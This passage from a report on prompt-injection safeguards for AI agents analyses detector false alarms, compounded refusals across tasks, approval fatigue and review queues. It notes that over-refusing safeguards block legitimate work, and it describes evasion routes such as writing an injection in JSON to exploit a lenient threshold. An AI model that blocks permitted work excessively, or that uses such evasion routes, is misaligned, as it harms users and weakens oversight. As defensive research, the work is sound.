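One way to reduce false alarms is to train the detector on more harmless text that looks like an attack. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such prompts and retrained the detectors with them. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written to resemble attacks, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell more, from 46.1% to 39.0%, though the change was not statistically significant across the five training runs. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to the false-alarm rate on the public prompts.

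The detectors apparently learned to recognise the style of the added prompts. PIGuard's improvement on NotInject may likewise come partly from learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the sentences for PIGuard's extra training and the NotInject test sentences, and Li and Liu used the same kind of prompt for both.

Hard examples from real traffic might work better. Shire and Kim didn't test this, and they don't claim the approach has reached its limit. An operator with a few hundred wrongly flagged emails could try it, setting some aside for testing.

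### How refusals add up over a task

An agent often reads many items before it finishes a task, and a false alarm on any of them may stop it. Suppose a task involves 20 harmless items and the flag has a false-alarm rate of 1% on each. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one item is flagged is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

Now suppose that the task also needs three fields from a quarantined reader, and the confidence floor withholds each field 5% of the time. The share of clean tasks stopped rises to

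1 − 0.99^20 × 0.95^3 = 30%.

The table gives the share for tasks of different lengths.

| Harmless items read | Stopped by the flag alone | Stopped by the flag or the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 30% |
| 50 | 39% | 48% |

These figures assume that all the errors are independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a detector that wrongly flags one page of a software manual will probably flag the next. If all the errors fell on the same tasks, errors on the 20 items and three fields would stop only 5% of tasks. If no two errors fell on the same task, they would stop 35%. In either case, the user is likely to see far more refusals than the 1% on the detector's data sheet.

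An operator can also start from the share of clean tasks they are willing to stop. If that share is at most 5%, split about evenly between the two controls, the flag can have a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.13% per item, and the floor can withhold no more than 0.84% of the answers for each field. Setting a conformal threshold for a 0.13% rate requires a minimum of nearly 800 harmless items.

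It is less certain how many stopped items cause tasks to fail. Liu counted a task as blocked after a single false alarm, but ran the tool calls without an agent, and a live agent might manage without the missing item. For instance, an agent that never sees the confirmation of a password change may still go on to pay a bill, or it may change the password twice. Agents coped well with blocked actions in the experiment by Hagag and colleagues, but the system told them about each block, so the result may not apply to text that disappears without notice.

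Attackers can also trigger false alarms to deny people a service, as Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) demonstrated in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*.

### Stricter settings and the off switch

Making either control stricter stops more errors and attacks, but it also blocks more correct answers and harmless content. In the example of 1,000 invoice totals, raising the floor from 0.80 to 0.95 withholds 150 more answers, 60 wrong and 90 right. In the email example, lowering the flag threshold stops 15 more harmless emails for every extra attack it catches. Akinrele and Gowda warn that even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable when most prompts are harmless.

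People who find a safeguard unusable tend to switch it off. No published study seems to have measured this for injection flags, but there is evidence from coding agents, which ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of such agents and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

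This can make a strict setting less safe than a lenient one. The company's detector catches 70% of attacks at a threshold of 0.8 and 90% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. If the extra false alarms lead more than about 22% of users to switch the detector off, the stricter setting catches fewer attacks overall, because 0.78 × 90% is about 70%. This assumes that attackers target all users equally and that nobody switches off the detector at the lenient setting.

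Other people leave the safeguard on but stop reading the warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative. The developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it was making the classifier the default, but the testers' decline during a session doesn't depend on the classifier.

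Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust.

The clerk who reviews flagged emails could easily fall into this habit. If one email in a thousand is an attack, about 97% of flags at the 0.8 threshold are false alarms, so releasing a flagged email is nearly always right. If the detector catches 70% of attacks and the clerk recognises only 13.6% of those, together they stop less than 10% of attacks. A clerk who can compare the email with a purchase order may do much better than a programmer looking at a command, but an operator should measure this before relying on it.

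### Separate thresholds and cleaner inputs

False-alarm rates differ so much between emails, web pages and tool outputs that a single threshold for all of them looks crude. An operator can instead set a separate threshold for each source, using harmless examples from that source. Shire and Kim suggest this but have not tested it, and they warn that an attacker could exploit a threshold that depends on something the attacker controls. For example, if JSON text gets a lenient threshold, an attacker can write the injection in JSON. The pipeline should therefore choose the threshold by the channel the text arrived through, such as the invoice inbox or the calendar tool.

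The closest evidence comes from the source label that Liu gave Sheltron, which sharply reduced its false alarms on τ-bench. On AgentDojo's clean outputs, the label lowered the false-alarm rate from 28.6% to 10.6% at the default threshold. However, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the catch rate fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo and rose slightly on τ-bench, from 92.3% to 95.2%. The label seems to have lowered Sheltron's scores without making it reliably better at telling attacks from harmless text.

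Removing markup has a similar effect. PIGuard flags far fewer tool outputs once their field names are removed, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it still catches only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections. These changes are worth making because they add almost no overhead and spare users many false alarms, but they don't make a detector useful if it can't recognise the attacks in that kind of text.

### The user's task as context

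Giving a detector the user's request has had mixed effects on false alarms, though in principle it should reduce them. When Liu gave Sheltron the request, it flagged 26.0% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs instead of 10.6%. The effect was much larger on τ-bench, where it flagged 69.7% instead of 4.4% and false alarms affected 85% of the tasks. Detectors trained to use the request may do better.

Liu's two judge models, which also saw the request, flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of τ-bench's harmless outputs at a threshold of 0.5. Those rates are tolerable for a single output, but the false alarms affected 9 to 10% of tasks. Liu didn't run the judges without the request, so we don't know how much seeing it helped.

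Training on examples from the application looks more promising. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that a detector trained this way missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms on their own tests, and did well on outside benchmarks. Shire and Kim note that a language model generated the harmless examples in those tests and included typical attack words in them. Training on hard examples also looked very effective on such text in PIDS-Bench, so a test on real messages would be more convincing.

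### Partial answers

When the pipeline withholds one field, it doesn't have to withhold the others. The assistant could report that the invoice is for 4,180 euros and that it has held back the due date because the reader's confidence in it was low. The user can then look up one date instead of processing the whole invoice.

If each of a record's three fields is independently withheld 5% of the time, 14% of records are missing at least one field, but only one in 8,000 is missing all three. On average, the user still gets 95% of the values. An all-or-nothing rule would withhold that 14% of records entirely.

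No published study appears to have tested whether partial answers make people more willing to keep a safeguard on. The case for them rests on arithmetic and common sense. Partial answers are less useful when an action needs every field, since the assistant can't make a payment without an amount. They are riskier after an injection flag, because an attacker who controls part of the email may have influenced the fields that look fine. The notice should come from ordinary software, name the missing field without quoting the suspicious text, and go only to the user.

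### Fewer and better reviews

A review queue works only if reviewers are still paying attention when an attack arrives. The most direct way to help them is to send them fewer items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft's argument that systems should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. A company processing invoices could have people review every flagged invoice above 5,000 euros and every change of bank details, while smaller flagged invoices wait for an automatic match with the purchase order.

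Choosing items by uncertainty is less reliable. Akinrele and Gowda suggest passing doubtful cases to a more expensive model or a person. But in PIDS-Bench, only about 5% of the harmless prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9, while nearly a third scored 0.9 or more. A queue limited to doubtful cases would miss most false alarms because the detector scores them as high as real attacks. The more expensive model would also have to check the confident flags, which is affordable if there are few of them.

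Containing the agent also reduces the number of questions it asks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, cut permission prompts by 84%. A quarantined reader similarly justifies a higher flag threshold for emails, so the clerk gets fewer false alarms.

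The information shown to the reviewer also matters. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, but people may well also read a plan more carefully than a line of code. If so, the clerk should see the amount, supplier, purchase order and flagged passage side by side, instead of a message that the email scored 0.91.

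*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue and tracking their approval rates over time. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work for quarantined content.

### Watching refusals on clean traffic

A detector's alarm count doesn't show whether it is stopping attacks or honest suppliers. Running tasks known to be harmless through the whole pipeline shows how often legitimate work is stopped, though not how often attacks are. The company could keep 100 old invoices that it has already checked and paid, process them again every month in a test environment, and count how many fail to finish. If 18 fail, the true failure rate for harmless invoices is probably between 12% and 27%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to reveal when a new detector version stops many more of them.

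This is one of the best-supported remedies, because false-alarm rates carried over between Liu's two agent benchmarks much better than catch rates did. An attacker also can't influence old invoices that the company has verified. The set should include some awkward cases, such as a corrected invoice that tells the reader to disregard the previous one, or a security bulletin that quotes an attack. The company should report the results for these cases separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary texts.

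The company can test its reviewers in the same way by adding a few harmless fake attacks to the queue. If a clerk releases nearly every flagged email, the flags may be poor or the clerk may have stopped reading. If the clerk still stops the fake attacks, the detector needs work. If the clerk releases those too, a better detector alone won't solve the problem, and the company should shorten the queue or change who works on it.
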